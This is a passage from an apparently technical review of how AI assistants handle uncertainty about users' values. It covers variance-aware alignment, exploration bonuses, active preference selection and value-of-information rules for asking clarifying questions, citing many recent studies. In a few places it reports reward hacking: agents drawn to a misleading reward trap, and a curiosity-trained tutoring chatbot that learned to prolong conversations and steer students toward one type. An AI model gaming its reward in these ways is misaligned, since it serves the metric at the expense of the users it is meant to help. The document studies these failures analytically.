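A very large c gives the average, and a c close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2c from the average, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. With other distributions, that rule can be too pessimistic. For the odd response, c = 0.5 gives a cautious score of 0.8, but the uncertainty-weighted version gives −1, lower than any of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%, and that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the models' lack of knowledge.

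### Keeping a chatbot close to what it already does

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the scores alone and instead limit how far training can change the chatbot. Ordinary training often limits the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the chatbot's responses. They multiply each term by the variance σ² of the reward models' scores, so that a change costs more where the models disagree. The best chatbot under this limit follows:

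**new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ (kσ²))**

Here k sets how tight the limit is. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and both score 2, but the first has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 4. With k = 1, training makes the first response about 4.5 times as likely as the second.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, if the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, this method is no more likely than an unweighted limit to leave the chatbot worse than before training. In a simulation with 1,000 possible responses, the method reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances ranged from 3 to 100. When they ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. The method helps little unless some responses are much more uncertain than others.

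The 2025 continuation, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested the method on three language models. For each of seven combinations of language model and scoring method, the researchers trained 80 chatbots with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version. They then estimated how often training made the chatbot worse. These are four of the seven results:

| Language model | Source of scores | Worse after ordinary training | Worse after variance-aware training |
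|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

Variance-aware training reduced the risk of bad results in all seven combinations, but the average score did not change significantly in any of them.

### When disagreement between people counts as doubt

In six of those seven combinations, the uncertainty came from a language model's range of scores rather than from an ensemble. The researchers asked the model to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value, widening the range if the population was "likely to disagree strongly". The method then treated the middle of the range as the true score and the rest as noise.

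Suppose half of readers would give a poem 90 and the other half 10, while everyone would give another poem between 45 and 55. Both ranges have a midpoint of 50. If all scores within a range are equally likely, as the researchers assumed, the variances are 533 and 8.3. Training would therefore treat the divisive poem as 64 times as uncertain and push the chatbot towards the bland one. Now suppose earlier conversations have shown that this user loves poems like the divisive one. There is no longer any uncertainty about what the user wants, but training would still penalise the divisive poem because other people disagree about it.

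A developer might still choose the bland poem for a stranger, to avoid giving anyone something they would hate. To make that choice, the developer must decide how to weigh one person's enjoyment against another's disappointment. They would still have to decide this after collecting more ratings, but asking the stranger what they like might make it unnecessary.

Other recent methods also treat disagreement as a reason for caution. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, notes that developers can use the variance from Lou and colleagues' reward model as a penalty in training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has one true answer and gives more weight to comparisons on which raters are consistent. If most raters wanted the cheapest flight, this approach could treat someone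 who always wanted the fastest as unreliable.

Penalising disagreement can look better in tests than it is for users. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on split votes and scored each response by a low percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. At the 16th percentile, for instance, the score is the mean minus one standard deviation. Lower percentiles led to better responses, as rated by a single large reward model. That model gives each response one score, so the test could not show whether users who disagreed with its ratings were worse off.

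A 2026 method does measure the two kinds of disagreement separately. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with both:

**adjusted value = estimated value ÷ (1 + λ(α × disagreement between models + β × disagreement between raters))**

Here α and β are weights, and λ sets the overall strength of the discount. Singha tested the method on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap that offered a misleading reward. Agents hit the trap 16.2 times on average with ordinary learning, 4 times with a discount for disagreement between models, 9 times with a discount for disagreement between raters, and about 0 times with both.

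The separate weights are an improvement, but Singha set both to 0.5. At λ = 1, an action with an estimated value of 8 would then drop to 4 whether a disagreement of 2 was among the models or among the raters. Only disagreement among the models calls for more training data. The three raters were also simulated, and Singha designed two of them to be tempted by the trap or erratic about it, so disagreement among the raters was always a warning sign. A designer could set β to zero for questions of taste, but the method can't identify those questions.

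### When agreement between models counts as knowledge

The opposite mistake is to treat agreement between reward models as knowledge of what the current user wants. Suppose 60% of users would gain 6 points from having their flight rebooked, and the other 40% would lose 6 points. After 10,000 comparisons, each reward model in an ensemble would score rebooking about 0.41 higher than leaving the flight alone, with a spread of only about 0.02. A variance penalty would barely change that difference. Even worst-case optimisation would select rebooking, because every model scores it higher.

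If a designer takes this agreement to mean that rebooking is 99% likely to suit the current user, the assistant will defer only to users who decide wrongly less than 1% of the time. With users who decide wrongly 10% of the time, it will rebook without checking and earn an average of 1.2 points instead of 3.0. The 40% who dislike the change will also lose out every time the assistant rebooks, because this error belongs in V and does not average out for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between people can bias the estimated rewards and produce a chatbot that suits its intended users poorly.

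Current assistants often show too little caution about users' values, though not necessarily for this reason. Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations in which a user's earlier preference still held, had become uncertain or had changed. They also asked people which kind of reply they preferred in each situation:

| The earlier preference | People preferred a reply that acted on it | Models mainly acted on it |
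|---|---|---|
| Still held | 90.4% | 83% |
| Had become uncertain | 8.5% | 59% |
| Had changed | 6.2% | 52% |

When the preference was uncertain, people mostly wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer options. Only 36.9% of the models' own replies took one of these approaches. Yet when given four written replies, the models picked a suitable one 82.4% of the time. They could also follow a suitable approach almost every time when told which one to use.

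Language models generated the users and situations in these conversations, so the rates may differ in real use. Still, the gap suggests that measuring value uncertainty more accurately would not be enough to make these models careful. Dey and colleagues tried five simple interventions, including giving the models a record of the user's preferences and having them reason about how certain each preference was, but none worked consistently. Training the models to match people's choices in each situation helped more, including with unfamiliar users and styles of conversation.

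## How does confusing the two distort exploration?

Exploration means trying a reply partly to learn from the result, which is worthwhile only if the result can improve later replies. Rewarding an assistant for every unpredictable reaction may teach it to seek out noise. But if its designer treats all unpredictability as noise, the assistant may never find a better way to reply.

### Two reply styles

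Suppose an assistant can reply in two styles, and assume for now that pleasing users is the same as helping them. Long experience shows that style A pleases 60% of users. Style B is new and equally likely to please 30% or 80% of them. Its expected rate is 55%, so an assistant that optimizes only its next reply will always use A.

If a pleased user counts as 1 and any other user as 0, the variance of the feedback is p(1 − p), where p is the expected rate. That gives 0.240 for A and 0.2475 for B, so the two reactions are almost equally hard to predict. Like entropy, variance splits into a learnable part and noise:

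**total variance = variance of the possible rates + average of rate × (1 − rate)**

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.240 | 0.2475 |
| Learnable part | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Noise | 0.240 | 0.185 |

If the assistant knew B's rate, it would use B if that rate were 80% and A otherwise. This would please 70% of users on average instead of 60%, so the knowledge is worth 0.1 per later use.

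A single trial provides some of that knowledge. If the first user likes B, the probability that its rate is 80% rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and B's expected rate rises to 66%, so the assistant should switch. If the first user doesn't like B, the probability falls to 0.22 and the assistant should stay with A. On average, the trial raises the success rate of later replies by 3.5 percentage points. The trial reply itself has an expected success rate 5 percentage points lower than A's, so the expected gain exceeds this loss after two later replies.

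Designers can encourage such trials with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying things. A bonus based on total variance would be nearly the same for A and B. It would also be highest for a style known to please exactly half of users, however often the assistant had used it. A bonus based on the learnable part of the variance is zero for A and shrinks towards zero for B as B's rate becomes clear.

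### The noisy television

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into this problem decades ago. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the original curiosity bonus, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors. An agent usually predicts badly in unfamiliar places, so the bonus should send it somewhere new. But if a television shows random images, the agent's errors never fall, so it may keep watching forever.

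Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this literally. Their agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and earned a reward only at the end. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time when given one. They then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned much more slowly, although some still reached the goal consistently after long training.

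Better predictions would not solve the problem. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected bonus equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent seeks out the most random events. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the same failure in terms of the value of information, which does not increase when the agent watches the television.

A chatbot with a bonus for surprising reactions could fail in the same way. Users nearly always answer "Your flight is booked" with "thanks", so that message would earn almost no bonus. If half of users laugh at a joke about the airline and half ignore it, the joke would earn a bonus of one bit every time. The chatbot could learn to joke, or to provoke people, instead of booking flights.

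One early remedy was to have the agent predict only things that its actions could affect. This fails when the agent's actions trigger the unpredictable events, as with the remote control in the maze. A chatbot is always in this position, because its messages set off the user's reactions.

Another remedy is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses one network to predict what will happen and a second to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is that estimate minus the current error, so random images should produce no bonus on average. The agent explored more of a maze and scored higher on Atari games than earlier methods, but the paper describes the general problem as open.

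The earlier error needs to be estimated as an average. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent received a bonus based on how much its error fell after each single update. Random variation sometimes looked like progress, so the agent spent only 14.6% of its early training in the part of its world it could learn to predict. By the end, its average prediction error was 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

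### Learnable but useless

Some uncertainty is learnable but not worth resolving, such as whether a user likes jokes when the task is to choose a flight. Young derives an exact formula for this. Suppose an assistant wants to predict a target, such as which flight the user would choose, and the target depends on hidden facts about the user. The value of an observation is then:

**fall in uncertainty about the target = information about the hidden facts − information it would still give about them if the target were known**

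Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a user wants the cheapest or the fastest flight, or whether they like jokes, and the two preferences are unrelated. A reliable reaction to a joke gives 1 bit of information about the user. It would give the same 1 bit if the assistant already knew which flight the user wanted, so it gives 0 bits for choosing the flight. An assistant that only maximised information about the user would rate telling the joke as highly as asking whether price or time matters more.

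*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar point about training chatbots. It proves that some existing exploration methods can be inefficient and proposes focusing on uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the chatbot.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without a separate bonus. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes the method as drawing one plausible hypothesis from the agent's beliefs and acting as if it were true.

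With the two reply styles, the assistant would first draw a rate for B. Half the time it would draw 80% and use B, and the other half it would draw 30% and use A. After one pleased user, it would choose B 73% of the time. If B pleased only three of its first ten users, it would choose B about 0.3% of the time. It would never choose a style merely because reactions to it varied.

Raising a chatbot's sampling temperature also makes it try different replies, but ignores what the chatbot has learned. An assistant that picked between A and B at random would still use B half the time after finding that B pleases only 30% of users, and would please 45% of users instead of the 60% it could please by always using A.

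Thompson sampling also never chooses an action that isn't the best one under at least one hypothesis. In the flight example, the assistant draws either "wants the cheapest" or "wants the fastest" and books the matching flight. It never asks "price or time?" or shows both flights, because under either hypothesis booking the matching flight is better.

Drawing a hypothesis is difficult with large models. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that computing an exact distribution over reward functions is impractical for nearly all reward models of this size. Developers usually draw one member of an ensemble instead, so the quality of exploration depends on how well the ensemble represents what the data leave uncertain.

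### Choosing which replies people compare

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers want to collect the ones that teach a reward model most. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, provided early evidence that careful selection could save a lot of them. They repeated four steps:

1. Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 candidate replies to a prompt.
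2. An exploration rule picked two of them.
3. A simulated rater, based on the larger Gemini Pro, chose between the two.
4. A reward model made of ten small networks learned from the choice.

They compared four rules:

| Rule | How it picks the two replies |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | At random, but favouring replies with high predicted scores |
| Infomax | The pair whose winner the ten networks disagree about most |
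| Double Thompson sampling | The favourite of one randomly drawn network, then a different reply that another draw favours |

To test each rule, the researchers used its reward model to pick the best of 100 replies, then had the simulated rater compare that reply with an ordinary one. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many. Infomax did well early but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of replies already known to be poor.

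When shown the same pair twice, the simulated rater gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues think a real person would rarely be so inconsistent, so they attribute most of the variation to differences between raters. The method therefore learned raters' overall preferences more quickly, but not what any one of them wants.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a larger chatbot with 9 billion parameters and an ensemble of 100 networks. The chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the system chose the pair for which the networks' predicted chances of winning had the greatest variance. That variance is the learnable part of the variance in the example of the two styles, except that the networks predict whether a reply wins the comparison instead of whether it pleases the user.

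One of their prompts was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater might choose between these almost at random, so a rule that favors pairs with unpredictable votes could rank this one highly. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which have different meanings.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the chatbot after every batch of comparisons, which helped considerably even without uncertainty estimates. The researchers' projected thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation, and the raters were again simulated.

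### When selection does not help

Later results are less consistent. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models write replies, used different rules to choose pairs, and had another language model judge them. They then used the comparisons in two ways: to train a reward model, and to train a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. These are the improvements over the starting model's benchmark scores:

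| Rule | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The last two rules are new. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the highest-scoring reply in one draw with the lowest-scoring reply in another, and DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues think these rules work because a chatbot learns more easily from a clear contrast, whereas double Thompson sampling often compares two strong replies. Infomax was about as good as random selection for training a reward model, but worse for training a chatbot. Reducing uncertainty about scores is therefore a different goal from finding good training examples.

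*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that active selection performed barely better than choosing pairs at random, while each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability. The study covered models with up to 7 billion parameters.

We can conclude little about learnable uncertainty from this null result, because the rule did not measure it. The rule first chose prompts for which the chatbot's replies had high entropy, then chose pairs with a large gap in estimated reward. A request for a poem has many possible replies, so the replies could have high entropy even if the system could predict exactly which poems people liked.

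*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its rule for sampling uncertain pairs consistently beats earlier ones. But when a rule fails, it can be hard to tell whether the rule or the uncertainty estimate caused the failure, since *RewardUQ* finds that most studies use one way of estimating uncertainty without comparing it with others.

Developers can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that give each rater their own β, which measures how closely the rater's choices follow their values. If two raters have the same values, the more careful one's answer is more informative.

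### Exploring for everyone and exploring for one user

Suppose that after many trials, style B turns out to please exactly 55% of users. The developer has nothing left to learn about its average rate, and A is better on average, so the developer might drop B. But perhaps 55% of users always like B and 45% never do. One trial would then show which kind of user the assistant is talking to:

| What the assistant knows about B | Learnable about the average rate | Learnable about this user |
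|---|---|---|
| It pleases 55% of users, and each reaction is random | 0 | 0 |
| It pleases 55% of users, and each user's reaction is always the same | 0 | 0.2475 |

If A pleases everyone 60% of the time, an assistant that tried B once with each user and kept it only for those who liked it would please users 82% of the time afterwards. As with the two groups of travellers, an ensemble's disagreement would not reveal this possible improvement, so a developer who used that disagreement to guide exploration would miss it.

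In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to explore what kind of user it was talking to. The chatbot taught simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. After each turn, another model estimated the student's type, and the chatbot earned a bonus equal to the rise in the probability assigned to the correct type. A surprising reply earned no bonus unless it improved that estimate. A language-model judge rated this chatbot's personalisation above an ordinary chatbot's 75% of the time.

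Small changes to the bonus caused problems. When the chatbot earned a bonus at every turn for how accurate the estimate was, instead of how much it had improved, it learned to prolong conversations. When the bonus rewarded certainty whether or not the estimate was right, the estimate became more certain but no more accurate, and the chatbot pushed students towards one type. It insisted on hands-on activities even with a student who had asked for stories.

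### Who bears the cost

Exploration usually makes the present user less likely to get a reply they like. A user who gets B in the first trial has a 55% chance of liking the reply instead of 60%, or only 30% if B turns out to be bad. If the assistant will send a million more replies, the trial should please about 35,000 more users, but the person who took part may never return to benefit. They can reasonably object to being experimented on when they came for help.

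Exploring to learn one user's own values is easier to justify, because the person who puts up with the exploration also benefits if they keep using the assistant. Someone who needs only one reply gains nothing, and even a returning user may get a worse conversation at first. Wan and colleagues found that the chatbot with the 75% win rate for personalisation won only 40% of comparisons on overall conversation quality. A version whose bonus used the logarithm of the probability won 74% on personalisation and 57.5% on quality, so learning about the user doesn't have to make the conversation worse. The quality ratings also didn't account for each student's preferred way of learning, so they may not match what the students would have wanted.

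Developers can test experimental replies on paid raters, who have agreed to read them, instead of on users. But raters may want different things from the assistant's users, and they cannot reveal what the current user wants. If users do take part, double Thompson sampling is easier on them than infomax, because it shows replies that each have some chance of being the best, while infomax may show a poor reply just because its score is uncertain.

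Refusing to explore also has a downside. If B would please 80% of users, an assistant that always uses A gives each user a 20-percentage-point lower chance of a good reply. The 60% rate for A is known only because earlier users received A before anyone knew how well it worked. The acceptable amount of exploration therefore depends on how much a failed trial would harm the user. An unwelcome joke is easy to forgive, but an experimental reply to someone in crisis could do lasting harm. Asking a question also takes the user's time, but they can see what the assistant is trying to learn and decline to answer.

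## When is it worth asking the user?

A question takes up the user's time, and some users would rather leave than answer it. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer may change what the assistant does, and if that change improves the outcome enough to outweigh the time taken and the risk that the user leaves. Questions are more useful when the assistant is uncertain about the user's values and less useful when the user's replies are noisy, so an assistant that confuses this uncertainty with noise will ask at the wrong times.

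### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from deciding after an answer instead of before it:

**value of information = Σ p(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − value of the best action now**

In the flight example, the best action without asking is to show both flights, which is worth 6. After the user answers "price or time?", the assistant's belief in the flight they named is 1 − e. Booking that flight is then worth 10(1 − e), and showing both is still worth 6. The assistant takes whichever is better, so the question is worth max(10(1 − e), 6) − 6:

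| Chance of a wrong answer (e) | Best action after the answer | Worth | Value of the question | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Book the flight named | 10 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | Book the flight named | 9 | 3 | 0.531 bits |
| 0.2 | Book the flight named | 8 | 2 | 0.278 bits |
| 0.3 | Book the flight named | 7 | 1 | 0.119 bits |
| 0.4 | Either | 6 | 0 | 0.029 bits |
| 0.5 | Show both | 6 | 0 | 0 bits |

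At e = 0.4 the answer still carries some information, but not enough to make booking better than showing both.

The assistant should ask if the question would help the user more than it would bother them. If answering bothers the user as much as losing half a point, asking is worthwhile as long as e is below 0.35.

Some users may close the app when they see a question, and that outcome is worth 0. At e = 0.1, asking earns 9 from each user who stays, while showing both flights earns 6 from every user. Asking is therefore better only if the chance of leaving is below one third. At e = 0.3, that limit falls to one seventh.

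If users who want the cheapest flight are as likely to leave when asked a question as those who want the fastest, the assistant learns nothing about a user's values when they leave. Uncertainty about whether the user will leave is then purely residual reaction uncertainty, but it can still affect whether the assistant should ask. The assistant needs to forecast both whether the user will answer and whether the answer will be right.

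### Information that changes nothing

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* shows that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when the assistant's only task is to state probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic. An assistant that books flights has a different reward, so the two measures can differ.

The value of a question depends on what the assistant could do without asking it. If a better display raised the value of showing both flights from 6 to 9, the question would be worth nothing at e = 0.1, even though the answer would still provide 0.531 bits of information.

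Showing both flights is also a way of asking, since the user's pick reveals what they want. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows that, under very general assumptions, the most valuable set of products to ask a user to choose from is also the best set to recommend. An assistant that can display a few good options may therefore learn what it needs while helping the user.

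The two measures also disagree about when to stop. Suppose the user has answered "price" once at e = 0.1, so the belief in the cheapest flight is 0.9, and the assistant considers asking again. The second answer has an 18% chance of being "time", which would return the belief to 0.5. The assistant would then score 6 points by showing both flights instead of 5 by booking one. Any other answer would leave its decision unchanged, so the second question is worth 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 points.

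| | Value | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 3 | 0.531 bits |
| Second question, after "price" | 0.18 | 0.211 bits |

The assistant should ask once if each question takes away half a point. If it instead kept asking until the entropy of its belief fell below 0.1 bits, it would ask at least twice.

### Misjudging the reply

Having the assistant ask whenever it can't predict the reply can make outcomes worse. In the flight example, the reply always has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the assistant would ask at every value of e, including 0.5, where the answer is a coin toss and has no value. If one user in ten leaves when asked, asking at that point lowers the average outcome from 6 to 5.4. Tests with careful users would not reveal the problem, because the rule gives the right decision for them.

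An assistant can also trust the answers too much. Suppose it assumes that users never answer wrongly (e = 0) when the true error rate is 0.45. It asks, books whichever flight the user names, and expects to earn 10. It earns 5.5 on average, when it could have earned 6 by ignoring the answer and showing both flights.

This doesn't contradict the well-known theorem that free information never lowers the expected outcome for someone who then picks the best action. The proof requires each answer to be as likely as the assistant expects, which isn't the case here.

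Too little trust can lose more points than too much. An assistant that assumes e = 0.45 when the true rate is 0 never asks and earns 6 points instead of 10, while the overtrusting assistant loses half a point. The comparison depends on how bad a mistake is. If booking the wrong flight were worth −20 instead of 0, the overtrusting assistant would lose 9.5 points, and the undertrusting one would still lose 4.

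### Looking one question ahead or several

The calculations so far assume that the assistant will act immediately after the next answer. This one-step method can miss questions that are useful only in combination, as with Boutilier's ring of outcomes.

In the flight example, two questions can also be worth asking when one is not. At e = 0.4, one question is worth nothing. Suppose the assistant asks twice and the user's mistakes are independent. The two answers agree 52% of the time, and the assistant then puts a probability of 0.69 on the flight the user named, so booking it is worth 6.92. If the answers disagree, the assistant shows both flights, which is worth 6. The average is 6.48, which is 0.48 more than showing both flights without asking, but an assistant that looks only one step ahead would never ask either question.

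Planning further ahead requires much more computation. With five possible questions and two possible answers to each, there are 10 futures to evaluate after one question, 100 after two and 1,000 after three.

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a tree search like AlphaZero's. Its system, CUP, tries to find the one product or film a user wants among 300. A language model proposes questions, and the search simulates only the more promising conversations that could follow. A simulated conversation gets 1 point for the right item, loses 0.5 for a wrong one and 0.1 per turn, and gets a small bonus for information gain. In tests with simulated users, CUP found the right item more often and in fewer turns than earlier methods.

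However, CUP deletes every item that contradicts an answer, which assumes e = 0. If users answered wrongly one time in ten, the right item would survive four questions only 66% of the time, and no later answer could restore it once deleted. Looking further ahead does not help, because the search also assumes that every simulated answer is correct.

### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the agent from *Rational Clarification*, uses language models to estimate each part of the calculation. Given an ambiguous question such as who played Santa in "Miracle on 34th Street", which exists in several versions, it follows these steps:

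1. A language model writes five hypotheses about what the user meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, which gives its belief.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each hypothesis. The average, weighted by the belief, is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the user's reply, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores it.
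4. REVOIR subtracts the cost of messages. A message is free up to a word limit, after which its cost rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. A perfect answer is also worth 1.
5. If the user will be able to correct a bad answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now.
6. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than answering, and otherwise answers.

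REVOIR plans only one step ahead. It also simulates just one reply per hypothesis, so its plans account for little of the variation in how users who mean the same thing might reply.

To isolate the effect of using value, the researchers built a second version that maximises information gain but otherwise works the same way. They tested both on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users, and a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the most generous word limits:

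| | Questions | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The first answer is final** | | | |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | – | 0.553 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | – | 0.536 |
| **The user can correct answers** | | | |
| REVOIR | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |

For comparison, the same model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it only had to rephrase the correct answer. The main benefit of using value was therefore fewer questions, with a small improvement in the answers. When users could make corrections, the best setting for information gain was slightly more accurate than REVOIR's best, at 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, while REVOIR needed 3.6.

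REVOIR did better on simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of unfamiliar users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained for these tasks satisfied about 44% and asked around five times as many questions.

The researchers also tested users who weren't paying attention. At each turn, the simulated user had a 20% chance of giving a reply such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's model of the user did not allow for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods tested when its first answer was final. In further tests with Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy held up even when the chance of such a reply rose to 90%.

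This is a mild test of a wrong response model, because the inattentive users never gave a wrong answer. An assistant can easily recognise a non-answer and do what it would have done without asking. In the flight example, that fallback is worth 6. If 20% of users give a non-answer and the rest answer correctly, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6, or 9.2. If that 20% name the wrong flight instead, asking is worth 8. At 50%, the two values are 8 and 5, so wrong answers make asking worse than not asking. We can therefore learn little from this test about users who misread questions or tap the wrong button.

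### Waiting for a correction

Answering first and letting the user object can be better than asking. Suppose an assistant books a flight by guessing whether the user cares more about price or time, and the guess is right for half of users. If everyone with the wrong flight says so and changing the booking is free, all users end up with the right flight, and only half of them have to send an extra message. If the assistant had asked first, every user would have had to send one.

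This works only if users do object, so the assistant needs the chance of a correction, which is a fact about reactions. REVOIR estimates it from its uncertainty about what the user meant:

**chance of a correction = 1 − probability of the likeliest hypothesis**

When the two flights each have a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 regardless of the user or the answer REVOIR is considering. The researchers chose this shortcut to avoid simulating many more replies. It works well if the assistant acts on the most likely hypothesis and users object exactly when that hypothesis is wrong.

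The estimate fails badly with the user who always says "thanks". REVOIR's formula would still predict a correction half the time and so rank guessing first, but the user would silently keep the wrong flight half the time. If users correct a share r of wrong bookings, guessing is worth 5 + 5r, which beats showing both flights only if r is above 0.2 and asking at e = 0.1 only if r is above 0.8. In Huang's study of real conversations, users pushed back only 12% of the time when the assistant endorsed a mistaken claim. At that rate guessing would be worth just 5.6, though people probably notice a wrong flight more often than a mistaken belief.

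The estimate can also be too low. An assistant may be 95% sure what the user wants and still write a poor answer that the user rejects.

The formula also fails when one answer suits everyone. Asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film, the equivalent of showing both flights. Suppose five hypotheses are equally likely and such a list is a perfect answer under each. No user would need to correct it, but the formula puts the probability of a correction at 0.8. Ignoring any penalty for sending messages, REVOIR would value the list at 1.8, with 1 for the answer and 0.8 for the expected correction, even though a perfect outcome is worth only 1.

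The experiments could hardly expose these problems, because the simulated user was designed to object whenever an answer missed its meaning. When people reviewed a sample of the conversations, they would have accepted 10 of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. More than half of those answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. Real users may therefore not object to such mistakes, and REVOIR depends on their objections.

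A designer could instead have the language model predict, for each thing the user might mean, whether the user would accept the drafted answer. The designer could then use recorded conversations in which the right answer is known to measure how often people actually object.

### When a wrong answer matters more

Information gain doesn't account for stakes, so a question gets the same score whether a mistake would be trivial or serious. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that takes stakes into account. In their combined game, guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10.

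At each turn, a language model gives every animal or disease a probability, writes a few yes-or-no questions and predicts the answers. The agent calculates each question's value, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the highest-scoring question if its score is above zero.

In one example, each question carried a penalty of 0.05 points. The agent stopped after 8 questions about an animal, when it was 55% confident, because further answers were not worth the penalty. Stopping only at 90% confidence took 17 questions. When the task was to diagnose a patient, the 90% rule led to a wrong diagnosis after 9 questions, while the agent asked 13 and changed its diagnosis.

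The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings". It comes from the combined game with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, where Dong and colleagues compared the agent with the best alternative they could find at each cost:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
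| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The gain of 1.36 is at the middle cost, and the agent scored lower than an alternative at the two highest costs. The scores are totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before costs.

The paper's appendix gives different scores for the same model, game and cost. The agent earns 4.05 and the best alternative 3.79, a gain of only 0.26. Readers can recalculate these scores from the accuracies and question counts beside them, so 0.26 is the easier figure to trust. With GPT-4.1, the agent scored 0.77 more than the best alternative at a cost of 0.05, but 0.26 less at a cost of 0.01.

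These results are still respectable because the agent needed no tuning, while the alternatives needed a new setting, such as a different confidence threshold, whenever the penalty for asking changed. When predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, the agent with GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, the same as a rule that always asked four. Without any questions, the score was 0.17.

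At the highest cost, the agent earned 0.96 points less than one that never asked. An agent that valued its questions correctly would, on average, do at least as well as one that never asked, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. This agent must therefore have overvalued its questions.

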